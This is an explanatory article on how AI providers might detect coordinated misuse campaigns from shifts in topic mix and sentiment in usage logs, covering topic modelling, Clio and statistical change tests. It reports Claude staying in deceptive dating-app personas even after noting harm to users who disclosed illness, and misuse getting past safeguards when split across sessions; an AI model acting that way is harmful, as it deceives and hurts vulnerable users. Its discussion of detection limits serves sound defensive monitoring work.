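# Detecting Coordinated Misuse of AI Systems from Shifts in What Users Ask: Methods, Evidence and Limits

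## Misuse that shows only across many conversations

Companies that offer AI models keep usage logs, which record prompts and replies with the account and time. Providers search these logs for misuse such as fraud, propaganda or weapons work, often one conversation at a time. But some misuse is spread across many conversations that each look ordinary. Here, "campaign" means activity by one operator or group with one aim, usually through several accounts. A provider might notice a campaign as a change in the topic mix (the share of traffic on each topic in a given period) or in how positive or negative users' messages are on average. Whether that works, and whether it works before the harm occurs, depends partly on statistics and partly on what data the provider holds.

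*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026), an account of operations the company had disrupted on its own service, describes a network of fake dating apps that illustrates the problem. A China-based app studio used Anthropic's Claude models to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Claude then wrote the messages for the AI personas that made up about three quarters of the profiles in a user's feed. Gig workers supplied the rest, mainly to take live video calls or follow users back on social media. Users bought further messages with in-app coins. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and roughly 2.36 million messages, or about 170,000 a day.

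Anthropic writes that the deception and the payment scheme were "not visible from inside any exchange". The system prompt, the operator's standing instruction to the model, read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. It told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, but a legitimate role-play product might require that too. Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, including some where a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but still replied in persona, so "any exchange" is slightly too strong.

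Anthropic does not say that a topic shift exposed the network. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks that resell access to the model, and the company notes that its general detection of account abuse often catches such accounts.

Distillation campaigns, which train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, are similar in structure and larger. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI laboratories collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. One typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data, a request any honest customer might make. The pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Here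 the mix of requests was itself odd, whereas the dating apps' messages resembled ordinary companion chat and would probably have appeared in the topic mix mainly as more of it.

Misuse by smaller operations can also show only across many conversations. Anthropic's September report describes a Russia-based buyer of goods with both civilian and military uses, whose price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work came in pieces across later, smaller sessions.

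### Why scoring one conversation at a time falls short

The usual safeguard is a classifier, a program that scores how harmful a single prompt or reply looks. If a fraudster and an honest user have word-for-word identical conversations, both get the same score, so any threshold that flags one also flags the other. A better classifier does not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two users.

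Adding up the scores does not help much either. Monitoring systems commonly turn the scores into a violation rate for each user, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post. A thousand conversations that each score near zero give a rate near zero. In their example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single score per click leaves out what the user clicks on and how often, which is the information needed to tell the two apart.

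Their remedy was to have a model summarise each interaction and then summarise those summaries, hundreds at a time, which preserves the pattern across interactions. By February 2025, the worst real misuse they had found this way, apart from known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam, so the method had not yet been tested on much serious misuse. They also usually pooled the interactions of a single user. That works for detecting a click farm on one account, but detecting a campaign spread over thousands of accounts requires analysing many users together, for which Anthropic has a separate system called Clio.

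### Three kinds of event

What a monitor can count depends on how much a single message reveals. Some prompts reveal misuse on their own, such as one that openly asks for a password-stealing program, just as a single news story can reveal an earthquake. A classifier is the right tool for detecting such messages.

A flu epidemic, by contrast, is what researchers call a collective event. One person's post about being in bed with flu is no evidence of an epidemic, but a reader can still label the post as relevant. The monitor can therefore label every post, count the relevant ones and raise an alarm when the count rises above its usual level.

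A micro-event is an event that no single message reveals but many messages together can, so even labelling the messages fails. Sokolovsky, Gross and Bacardit (2021) introduced the term in *Is it feasible to detect FLOSS version release events from textual messages?*, which looks for traces of new versions of free and open-source software in the questions on a programming forum. They add that a micro-event causes no pronounced response in the community around it.

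The lack of labels leaves few training examples for detecting micro-events. A flu monitor can learn from thousands of posts that people have marked as relevant or irrelevant, but the only labels available for a micro-event apply to whole periods, such as whether a given week had a release. A year of weekly data therefore supplies 52 training examples, even if it contains millions of messages. Multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning, handles batches with incomplete labels, but it treats a batch as positive when at least one item in it is positive. Sokolovsky and colleagues point out that this assumes somebody could in principle label the items.

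Whether something counts as a micro-event depends on the available data as well as on the event. From text alone, the dating-app network comes close to being one. Once investigators know which accounts the studio controlled, they can label every message by its account, and the network no longer comes close. The distillation prompts fall in between, since an analyst who has noticed the template can search for its variants. The requirement of a weak response is also relative, because whether 170,000 messages a day is a pronounced change depends on how many the provider handles in total.

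### Topic detection and tracking

The search for events in streams of text, which researchers call topic detection and tracking, is much older than chatbots. It began with a pilot study that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored from September 1996 to October 1997, with teams from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Massachusetts and the company Dragon Systems. *Topic Detection and Tracking Pilot Study* (Allan, Carbonell and colleagues, 1998) defined an event as a unique thing that happens at some point in time. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 is an event, whereas volcanic eruptions in general are a class of events. The study used nearly 16,000 stories from Reuters and CNN, and annotators marked whether each story discussed each of 25 chosen events.

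The pilot study split detection into two tasks, and the split has lasted:

- Retrospective detection works on a finished archive. The program sorts the stories into groups, one for each event.
- On-line detection, also known as new event detection, takes the stories in order of arrival. The program has to decide whether a story is the first about some new event before it processes the next one.

Carnegie Mellon's on-line program turned each story into a list of word weights and computed its similarity to each story in a window of recent ones. The novelty score was 1 minus the highest of these similarities, so a story that resembled nothing recent scored close to 1.

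Detecting events in retrospect was much easier. *A Study on Retrospective and On-Line Event Detection* (Yang, Carbonell and Pierce, 1998) reported an F1 score of 82% for retrospective detection and 42% for on-line detection. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct.) In the pilot study, the on-line systems missed between 50% and 73% of new events and wrongly flagged between 1.2% and 3.5% of the stories that were not new. Allan, Papka and Lavrenko presented *On-Line New Event Detection and Tracking* (1998) at the same conference as Yang's group, and two years later Allan, Lavrenko and Jin (2000) titled a paper *First Story Detection In TDT Is Hard*.

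The 82% and 42% are not directly comparable, because the archive task measures how well groups of stories match events and the on-line task measures whether a program catches first stories. Current language models also represent meaning far better than the word counts used in 1998, so 42% is not an estimate of what a provider could achieve today. But a provider that wants to prevent harm needs the on-line version, and a live monitor still has to decide without the later information that an archive includes, which is one reason for the gap.

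The early systems mostly judged stories one at a time, which scales badly. At a false-alarm rate of 1.3% per message, a service with a million messages a day would get 13,000 false alarms. The alternative is to describe a whole period at once and look for changes in the description. Sokolovsky and colleagues call this the feature-pivot approach, and call classifying each document the document-pivot approach. The Massachusetts team had tried something similar earlier, in the pilot study, by searching for words whose use was heavily concentrated in a few days. The resulting groups of stories were fairly accurate but too small. In their list of open problems, Allan and colleagues suggested that two or three closely related stories, arriving together and unlike anything before them, would be a very good sign of a breaking event. This supports pooling evidence across messages, although each of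 those stories would still be plainly about the event.

Research later spread from news to Twitter, where the volume of posts became an obstacle because the most accurate programs slowed down with every document they processed. *Twitter-scale New Event Detection via K-term Hashing* (Wurzer, Lavrenko and Osborne, 2015) presented a method whose time and memory requirements stay constant as the stream grows. An AI provider's usage logs also differ in timing. People report an earthquake after it happens, but an operator may send prompts while still preparing the harm, so the logs can contain traces of an event that has not yet happened.

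### From a shift in topics to a response

Using those traces takes five steps. The provider must measure the mix of topics in a period, compare it with a baseline of past traffic, decide whether any change is real, find the accounts responsible, and act in time. A change is real if it is larger than the usual variation and not caused by ordinary users who happen to want the same thing. Failure at a late step can waste success at the earlier ones. Even a perfectly accurate alarm about companion chat would have done little against the dating apps if the provider could not then separate the studio's accounts from those of honest companion services.

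Suppose a provider judges its traffic in weekly batches of 10,000 messages. Each batch is a window. The baseline is the previous 100 weeks, which contained no campaigns and in which companion chat averaged 5% of messages. This week, a campaign sends 200 of the 10,000 messages, all of them companion chat, so its campaign share is 2% of messages. If those 200 messages come from 10 of the week's 2,000 active accounts, its campaign share is only 0.5% of accounts. Any figure for campaign share must therefore specify whether it is a share of messages or of accounts.

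Let p be the topic's usual share, s the campaign share of messages, and q the fraction of the campaign's messages that fall under the topic. If everyone else behaves as usual, the new share is

p′ = (1 − s)p + sq

which here gives 0.98 × 5% + 2% = 6.9%. Every topic that the campaign does not touch shrinks a little, so one that normally has 40% of the traffic drops to 39.2%. The same arithmetic works for an average sentiment score, with the usual average in place of p and the campaign's own average in place of q.

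Suppose the provider raises an alarm whenever companion chat exceeds 6.5%. The campaign triggers the alarm, but holidays, news and product launches also move the figure, and it exceeded 6.5% in 5 of the 100 baseline weeks with no campaign. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of campaign-free windows that raise an alarm, here 5%, or between two and three false alarms a year. (The pilot study counted false alarms per story, so its percentages are not comparable with this one.) Raising the limit to 7% would probably reduce false alarms, but the provider would then miss this campaign, which brings the figure to only 6.9%.

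## From usage logs to a topic mix and a sentiment score

The companion chat figures in that example, 5% in a usual week and 6.9% with the campaign, assume that every message already has a topic. Usage logs contain only text, so a program has to assign the topics before the messages in each can be counted. In the invented figures below, a service uses four topics and grows from 10,000 messages in week 1 to 12,000 in week 2. The second week includes 240 companion chat messages from a campaign.

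| Topic | Week 1 messages | Week 2 messages | Week 1 mix | Week 2 mix | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 4,000 | 4,704 | 40.0% | 39.2% | −0.8 |
| Writing | 3,000 | 3,528 | 30.0% | 29.4% | −0.6 |
| Study help | 2,500 | 2,940 | 25.0% | 24.5% | −0.5 |
| Companion chat | 500 | 828 | 5.0% | 6.9% | +1.9 |

All four counts rose because the service grew, but only companion chat gained share. This is why a monitor compares shares rather than counts. The changes in share always add up to zero.

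### Topics from word counts

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003), finds topics from word counts alone and ignores the order of the words. A topic in LDA is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A coding topic would give high probabilities to "function" and "error", and a companion topic to "miss" and "tonight". Each message is a mixture of topics. If θ₁ is the proportion of topic 1 in a message and φ₁(w) is the probability of the word w in topic 1, then the probability that any given word in the message is w is

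P(w) = θ₁φ₁(w) + θ₂φ₂(w) + … + θ_Kφ_K(w)

where K is the number of topics, which the analyst chooses in advance.

The program has no predefined list of topics. It searches for the word probabilities and topic proportions that best account for the messages. One common procedure first assigns each word in every message a random topic. It then goes through the words many times and reassigns each one, favouring topics that are common in the same message and that already contain the same word elsewhere. As a result, words that often occur together end up in the same topic.

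If 12 of a message's 20 words fall in the coding topic and 8 in the companion topic, the message counts as roughly 0.6 of a coding message and 0.4 of a companion message. The topic mix is the average of these proportions over all the messages in a window. In the table above, each message counted toward only one topic.

The program's topics have no names, so somebody has to infer what each one is about from its most probable words. Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023), in *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, fitted LDA with five topics to conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. One topic had "code", "file", "return" and "error" among its top words and was easy to recognise as programming. Others were vaguer, such as one whose top words were "make", "time", "write", "people" and "way". Short prompts are also difficult, because a six-word message provides little evidence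 about its mix of topics.

### Topics from embeddings

Word counts also miss paraphrases. "My code crashes" and "the program keeps failing" have no word in common, so LDA can connect them only through other messages. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If we treat each list as the coordinates of a point, the points for these two sentences are close together.

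The usual way to turn the points into topics is an algorithm called k-means:

1. Choose the number of groups, k, and place k centres among the points, often at random.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Each group, or cluster, then serves as a topic, and its share of the messages is that topic's share of the mix. Every message belongs to exactly one cluster, even if it fits badly. The borders between clusters can also be fairly arbitrary. Anthropic's researchers found that k-means worked surprisingly well on conversations with Claude, but they describe the conversations as a continuum of types without clear gaps. Messages near a border can therefore change topic when a cluster's centre moves slightly.

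If the provider embeds the raw text, conversations may also end up together because they share a layout or style. Summarising each conversation first reduces this problem. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that conversations with similar content but different structures then get closer embeddings.

### Clio

Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues presented in *Clio* (December 2024), is Anthropic's version of this approach. It has four main stages:

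- **Facets.** A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants overall or which language the conversation is in. Each answer is a facet. The answer about the user's request is a summary of at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details.
- **Clusters.** A separate model turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the embeddings.
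- **Descriptions.** A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from a cluster and 50 similar summaries from just outside it. It then writes a name and a description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.
- **Hierarchy.** Claude groups the clusters under broader headings, and those under broader ones still, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen categories and work down to thousands.

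In one chat from a public collection, a user wanted a caption for a video about marketing for small businesses. Clio put the chat in a cluster about social media captions. That cluster belonged to a broader group about social media content, which in turn belonged to one about digital marketing.

The question used in the first stage determines which conversations are grouped together. Tamkin and colleagues note that this question can be about a user's prompting style instead of the topic. That could be more useful for finding a campaign, since the distillation prompts shared a template as well as a subject. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the system, reports that staff used this method that September to find a network of spam accounts with similar prompt structures.

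The sampling method also affects the mix. In some runs, Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random, which gives long and short conversations equal weight. In others, they drew Claude's replies at random and then kept one per conversation, which favours long conversations. A campaign that sends single prompts would make up a larger share of the first kind of sample than of the second, even if its behaviour were the same.

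#### Accuracy and cost

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without the list of categories, then received the list and assigned each cluster to the best match. 94% of the chats ended up in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, the figure was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of that drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing and summarising such material, and part to overlap between the categories.

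They also checked the stages by hand on real conversations. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and on average about 3% of the conversations in a cluster clearly did not belong there. The summaries' main fault was leaving out some requests in long conversations on several subjects. LDA has an advantage here because it can divide such a conversation between topics.

The 94% figure is good evidence that Clio can measure large, familiar topics, but weak evidence that it can measure rare ones. The 20 categories averaged about 970 chats each, or 5% of the set. If one more topic had made up 0.1% of the chats, or about 20, Clio could have misplaced all of them and overall accuracy would have fallen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The test also supplied the correct categories at the last step, which a provider looking for an unknown campaign would not have. When Clio had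 to create its own headings for the same chats, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technical troubleshooting.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They do not publish the values of k because these could reveal how much coordinated activity would probably fail to form its own cluster.

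Cost is a smaller obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices, if conversations average 1,000 tokens (word pieces). The first stage, in which a model reads every conversation, costs $45. Naming the clusters costs $3.75, and building the hierarchy costs 6 cents. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would pay about $490 a day to process them all.

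### Similar tools and successors

Tamkin and colleagues cite similar counts for other services. One study sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 categories, and another derived 66 common uses from 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. Both studies describe what people use the services for and were not attempts to detect campaigns.

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania, which follows the same general plan as Clio but adds a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Anthropic had not released Clio's code, so the Google team wrote a simplified version for comparison and set the number of clusters so that each contained about 150 conversations on average.

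Google's next system, described in *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, October 2026), drops embeddings. A language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each text. The program counts the keywords and gives the most frequent ones to the model, which proposes a set of topics. The model then assigns each summary to a topic, or to none if nothing fits. The same steps are repeated within each topic to produce subtopics. A rare subject may therefore be missing from the first list of topics and appear only among the subtopics, where its keywords are more likely to be among the most frequent.

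To compare the systems, Cohen and colleagues gave a language model several texts from one cluster and asked it to pick the matching description from a short list. It did much better with CALLIOPE's clusters than with Urania's. It did about equally well with both when asked to spot the one text from a different cluster. CALLIOPE's advantage was therefore mainly in describing clusters, and less in forming them. CALLIOPE also costs more, because a model has to reread each text's summary at every level. One run on over a million short utterances cost about $175, against $40 for Urania.

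Cohen and colleagues' most relevant criticism for detecting campaigns is that clustering with fixed embeddings handles emerging topics poorly, because those topics may be absent from the embedding model's training data. But CALLIOPE works on fixed batches and does not yet update its topics as messages arrive. Its developers say that distinguishing noise from a real new trend while protecting privacy is an open problem.

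### What a topic mix loses

A topic mix reduces thousands of messages to a few numbers, so small groups are the easiest to miss. In the table, the campaign accounts for 29% of companion chat in week 2 but only 2% of all messages. A group of 20 messages could change any topic's share by at most 0.17 percentage points. If the provider analysed a random tenth of its traffic, it would have only about 24 of the campaign's 240 messages. The mix also doesn't show who sent the messages. Companion chat's share would be 6.9% whether the 240 messages came from one operator or from 240 newcomers sending one each.

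The number of topics affects how easy a campaign is to spot. If the provider had merged writing and companion chat into a single creative topic, that topic's share would have risen from 35% to 36.3%, a change that is easy to overlook. If it had instead divided companion chat into ten subtopics, each with 0.5% of the traffic, and the whole campaign had fallen into one of them, that subtopic would have grown about fivefold, from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

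However, finer topics are noisier. A topic with 0.5% of 10,000 messages has about 50 messages in a typical week, and chance alone commonly moves that count by seven or so, which is 14%. For coding, with 4,000 messages, chance commonly moves the count by a little over 1%. Having more topics also makes it more likely that at least one will jump by chance. No single number of topics is best for every campaign, so a hierarchy such as Clio's helps by letting an analyst look at several levels at once.

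### Keeping the weeks comparable

The table assumed that "companion chat" meant the same thing in both weeks, which may not be true if the provider fits a new topic model each week. Deng and colleagues fitted LDA three times: to about 52,000 conversations from before April 2023, to about 40,000 from April to June, and to the two sets together. Finance was topic 2 in the first fit, topic 5 in the second and topic 4 in the third, so comparing topic 2 across the fits would have compared finance with something else.

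Renumbering is easy to correct by reading the word lists, but a topic's contents can also change. In the first fit, the topic that Deng and colleagues identified as news had "Russian" and "Ukrainian" among its top words. In the second fit, the news topic had "messi" and "Korean". They identified no news topic in the combined fit. They concluded that users' interest had moved from the war in Ukraine to a football match. That may be right, but the second topic's other top words included "URL", "result", "search", "query" and "web", so it may partly reflect prompts from a web-search tool. A difference between the two topics' shares would mean little because the topics contain different things.

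Even two fits to identical data can disagree, because LDA starts from random assignments. To reduce this problem, Lange, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative Shift Detection*, used a method called LDAPrototype. They ran LDA ten times, measured how closely each run's topics matched those of the others, and kept the run with the highest average match. This makes a single fit more reliable, but it does not link one week's topics to the next week's.

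The simplest way to make topic shares comparable over time is to fit the topics once, on the baseline, and sort all later messages into them. But messages on a new subject then have to go into an old topic. With k-means, the first messages about a new kind of fraud would go to the nearest centre, perhaps banking or customer service. A "none of these" category, like the one in CALLIOPE, at least keeps such messages visible.

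Fixed topics also require the rest of the system to stay the same. Anthropic plans to keep moving Clio to its latest models, and a new model may summarise the same conversations differently, which could shift the mix even if users had changed nothing. After each update, the provider would need to reprocess the baseline. The meanings of words can also shift within weeks, or even within minutes or hours, according to *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2024), a review of 48 papers.

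#### Topics that change over time

Dynamic topic models, a compromise between refitting and freezing, keep the same topics from one period to the next but let each topic's words change. The models that Adhya and Sanyal (2025) compare in *DTECT* store a probability for every combination of period, topic and word. In their example of Indian parliamentary questions about finance, common words such as "bank" stay near the top of the topic's word list for years, while "demonetisation" jumps in 2016, when India withdrew its high-value banknotes. To find words that jump like this, their program compares each word's highest probability in a topic with its average there, and gives less weight to words common in many topics.

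Computing time could be a problem for a provider that needs results every week. On 7,507 long speeches from United Nations debates, the classic dynamic topic model took more than three days (290,400 seconds). A newer neural-network model took 80 minutes but scored lower on a combined measure of how coherent the topics were and how smoothly they changed (0.086 against 0.124).

Lange and colleagues used a faster method, RollingLDA, on 795,800 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2009 to 2023. It fitted 50 topics to the first 12 months and then added one month at a time. It assigned each new month's words to topics based partly on its assignments from the previous four months, so a topic stayed recognisable but could still change. A statistical test then compared the words in each topic with those of the preceding months and found 68 changes in 156 months. The words most responsible for a change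 in the healthcare topic in October 2014 were "ebola", "drug", "africa", "worker" and "dallas".

The RollingLDA test checks for changes in the words used within a topic, whereas a topic mix records how large each topic is. A provider could use both. If a campaign's companion chats replaced ordinary ones and the topic's share stayed at 5%, the mix would not change, but the words within the topic might. The test is designed to detect abrupt changes and to allow for some gradual change in language.

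Lange and colleagues also tried to automate the next step, explaining each change. They gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the five articles that most often used the words responsible for the change. They asked it to classify the change as either a narrative shift, in which the newspaper had begun to tell a different story about the subject, or a result of new events. Three experts found narrative shifts in 37 of the 68 cases. The model labelled 60 cases as narrative shifts, and its labels matched the experts' only 57% of the time. Labelling every case a narrative shift would have matched 54% of the time. The model correctly described 31 of the 37 narrative shifts that the experts found.

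Larger models would probably do better, since this one was small even for its time. But the error matters for a provider that uses a model to explain why companion chat has grown. A model that tends to read meaning into every change could convincingly describe an ordinary rise in use as a campaign.

### How a program scores sentiment

A sentiment score is a number for how positive or negative a text is. VADER, a widely used free program, computes it from a lexicon, which is a list of words with ratings. Hutto and Gilbert, in *VADER*, presented the program in 2014 as a tool for social media posts. Human raters had scored each word from −4 to +4, and "great", for example, has a rating of 3.1. Grammatical rules then adjust the ratings. "Not" before a word reverses its direction, and "very", capital letters or exclamation marks strengthen it. If x is the sum of the adjusted ratings, the overall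 score is

score = x / √(x² + 15)

which always lies between −1 and +1. "Great answer" scores 3.1 / √(3.1² + 15), or about 0.62. "Write a function that sorts a list" contains no rated words and scores 0. VADER also reports what proportions of a text are positive, negative and neutral, as *Can You be More Social?* (2020) explains, and these add up to 1.

The provider averages the scores of all messages in a window to get a single figure. These averages tend to differ much less than individual messages do. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) counted a sentence as neutral if its VADER score was between −0.5 and 0.5. Both of these averages were in that range: 0.135 for the sentences in its human collection and 0.260 for those by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model that differed most from the human collection.

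#### Why prompts carry little sentiment

People post on social media partly to express opinions, but most prompts tell a program what to do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) gives the best measurement of sentiment in prompts. It covers 372 software developers at Google over nine weeks and the roughly 36,000 messages they sent to an AI coding assistant. The researchers left out the first message of each conversation, about 17% of the total, because they wanted to measure reactions to the assistant's replies, and had a language model rate the rest. Of all the messages, about 75% were rated neutral, 7% negative and 1% positive, so roughly nine in ten of the rated messages were neutral.

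Nam and colleagues scored an ordinary negative message −0.5 and an ordinary positive one +0.5. On that scale, their percentages imply an average of about −0.04. A campaign that sent 2% of the messages, all of them neutral instructions, would move the average by less than 0.001. Even if all its messages scored +0.5, the average would rise by only about 0.01. A campaign would have to be unusually emotional or very large to stand out in the average.

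The scores are also unreliable on prompts. The rating model often classed pasted error messages as negative, so Nam and colleagues added a step that separated the developer's own words from the pasted text. Even with this step, the program agreed with human reviewers only 75% of the time in a check of 150 messages. A lexicon would probably do worse on such text, since it rates "kill" as strongly negative even in an ordinary technical request like "kill the process".

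Deng and colleagues ran a standard text-analysis toolkit on the shared ChatGPT conversations and found that users' messages were mostly positive or neutral, with few negative ones. This result may differ from Google's 1% positive because the users were a mixed public, not professional programmers, or because of the scoring method. A provider that changed its scoring method could therefore see its sentiment score jump with no change in its users.

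Sentiment also depends on the stage of a conversation. *Analysis of Student-LLM Interaction in a Software Engineering Project* (2025) applied VADER to students' prompts. The first few messages were generally the most positive. Scores then fell in many conversations as students struggled with errors, and recovered slightly at the end. So even without any misuse, an influx of short conversations could raise a week's average while users' mood stayed the same, and a faulty model update could lower it by frustrating people.

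Researchers also have few examples for testing whether a program detects real shifts. Garcia and colleagues reviewed 48 papers and found only one dataset with labels showing when a change took place. That dataset concerned sentiment, but its text came from a football match, when many people react to the same events at once.

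## Testing whether the mix has changed

Companion chat's rise from 5% to 6.9% of messages, in the weekly example from the start, could be a campaign or just an unusual week. A z-score is the simplest way to judge. It is the number of standard deviations between a figure and its usual average, and the standard deviation measures how far the figure typically strays from that average. If x is this week's share, μ the average share in the baseline and σ the standard deviation, then

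z = (x − μ) / σ

The answer depends heavily on σ. If each of the 10,000 messages had an independent 5% chance of being companion chat, σ would be √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. The campaign's week would then have a z-score of 8.7, which would almost never happen by chance. But if σ were that small, the 5 baseline weeks above 6.5% would almost never have happened either. Events such as holidays move the share much more than random variation does. If the weekly shares follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 5 weeks in 100 above 6.5% implies a σ of about 0.9 points. The campaign's week then has a z-score of only 2.1, and an ordinary week scores that high about once a year. A provider therefore has to estimate σ from past weeks instead of calculating it from the number of messages.

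### A thousand topics at once

Factories have long used a limit of three standard deviations from the mean to decide when a machine needs attention. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an unchanged process crosses this limit in either direction once every 370 readings on average. The chance per reading is 0.0027, or 0.00135 for the upper limit alone.

For one topic this is a tolerable rate. But a provider that doesn't know what a campaign will be about has to watch many topics. If it checks 1,000 topics every day for unusual increases, it should expect

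1,000 × 0.00135 = 1.35

false alarms a day, or nearly 500 a year. The average is the same even if the topics rise and fall together, although the false alarms would then bunch on certain days. The true figure is probably higher, because news events make real topics jump more often than a normal distribution allows.

The provider could raise the limit to about 4.3 standard deviations. Each topic would then have a 0.00001 chance of a false alarm each day, which works out to one false alarm every 100 days on average across all 1,000 topics. However, a campaign confined to one topic would have to be 42% larger to reach the new limit.

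### One number for the whole mix

Another option is to reduce the whole mix to one number and run one test. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p₁ is the first topic's share this week, q₁ is its share in the baseline, and there are K topics, then

D(P‖Q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + p_K ln(p_K/q_K)

The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and positive otherwise. In the earlier table with four topics, companion chat contributes 0.069 × ln(6.9/5), or +0.0222, and the three topics that lost share together contribute −0.0188. The total is 0.0034.

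To interpret that number, the provider needs to know what divergence ordinary weeks produce. When nothing has changed, chance still gives an average divergence of about (K − 1)/(2n) for n messages across K topics. With four topics and 12,000 messages this is 0.000125, but with 1,000 topics it is 0.042, or twelve times the figure for the campaign's week. The provider should therefore calculate the divergence for each baseline week and see where the new week falls among them. A single message on a topic with no baseline traffic makes the divergence infinite, so programs usually add a small count to every topic.

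Baselines also go out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that the prompts people send to a deployed model change considerably over time. Divergence from a fixed baseline would therefore tend to grow even without a campaign, so a statistically significant change is not necessarily suspicious.

### Adding up evidence over several weeks

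A provider has more than one chance to notice a campaign that lasts for months. If the weekly scores are independent, the best possible test needs on average about ln(1/α)/D weeks to detect a campaign, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). Here α is the false-alarm rate and D is the divergence between the scores' distributions with and without a campaign. When a campaign raises a normally distributed score by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the companion chat campaign, which raises the score by 2.1 standard deviations, would take about two weeks to detect. A campaign that raised it half as much would take eight or nine weeks, because halving δ divides D by four.

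The best-known practical method is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It keeps a running total C of how far the recent z-scores have been above normal:

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + z − k)

The alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the shift the analyst wants to catch, so ordinary readings tend to lower C. Because C can't fall below zero, a long quiet period can't offset a later rise. With the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, the companion chat campaign would add about 1.6 to C each week and set off the alarm in the fourth week.

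The textbook chapter works through a set of 15 random readings whose average rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. None of the readings crosses the three-sigma limit (three standard deviations from the average), but the CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth. The chapter also calculates how many readings each method needs on average:

| Size of the shift (standard deviations) | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM |
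| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (false alarms) | 370.4 | 465.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small, lasting shifts much faster than the simple limit does, and with fewer false alarms. With weekly readings, a campaign that raised a topic by one standard deviation would take about ten weeks to detect instead of ten months. The simple limit is slightly faster for large, sudden shifts, so analysts often run both. After an alarm, they can restart the CUSUM total at h/2 instead of 0. This cuts the average wait for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent. A provider that had just banned a campaign's accounts could restart the total this way to check quickly whether the activity had stopped.

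All these figures are based on the assumption that readings are independent, but readings from usage logs can easily depend on one another. A three-week holiday that raises companion chat adds to the total in the same way as a three-week campaign. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this family of tests for monitoring deployed models, but argues that they should often test whether behaviour has changed given what came before. For companion chat, that could mean comparing this week's share with a forecast based on recent weeks and the season. Xie also points out that the old baseline may no longer be valid after a real change, so the provider may have to build a new one.

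### Finding when a burst began and ended

CUSUM is good at raising an alarm, but an investigator also needs to know which weeks to look at. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) describes a method for dating the start and end of a burst. In the simplest version, a topic is always in one of two states, normal or burst. Its share of messages is p₀ in the normal state and p₁ = s × p₀ in the burst state, where the analyst chooses s > 1.

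Each state has a cost for each week. If r of the week's d messages are on the topic, the cost of state i is

costᵢ = −ln[ (d choose r) × pᵢ^r × (1 − pᵢ)^(d − r) ]

which is low when the state's share fits the week's count well. Moving from normal to burst costs a further γ ln n, where n is the number of weeks and γ is usually 1. Moving back is free. The program looks for the sequence of states with the lowest total cost. It works forward one week at a time, using the rule

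Cⱼ(t) = costⱼ(t) + the smaller of [Cᵢ(t − 1) + cost of moving from i to j] over the two states i

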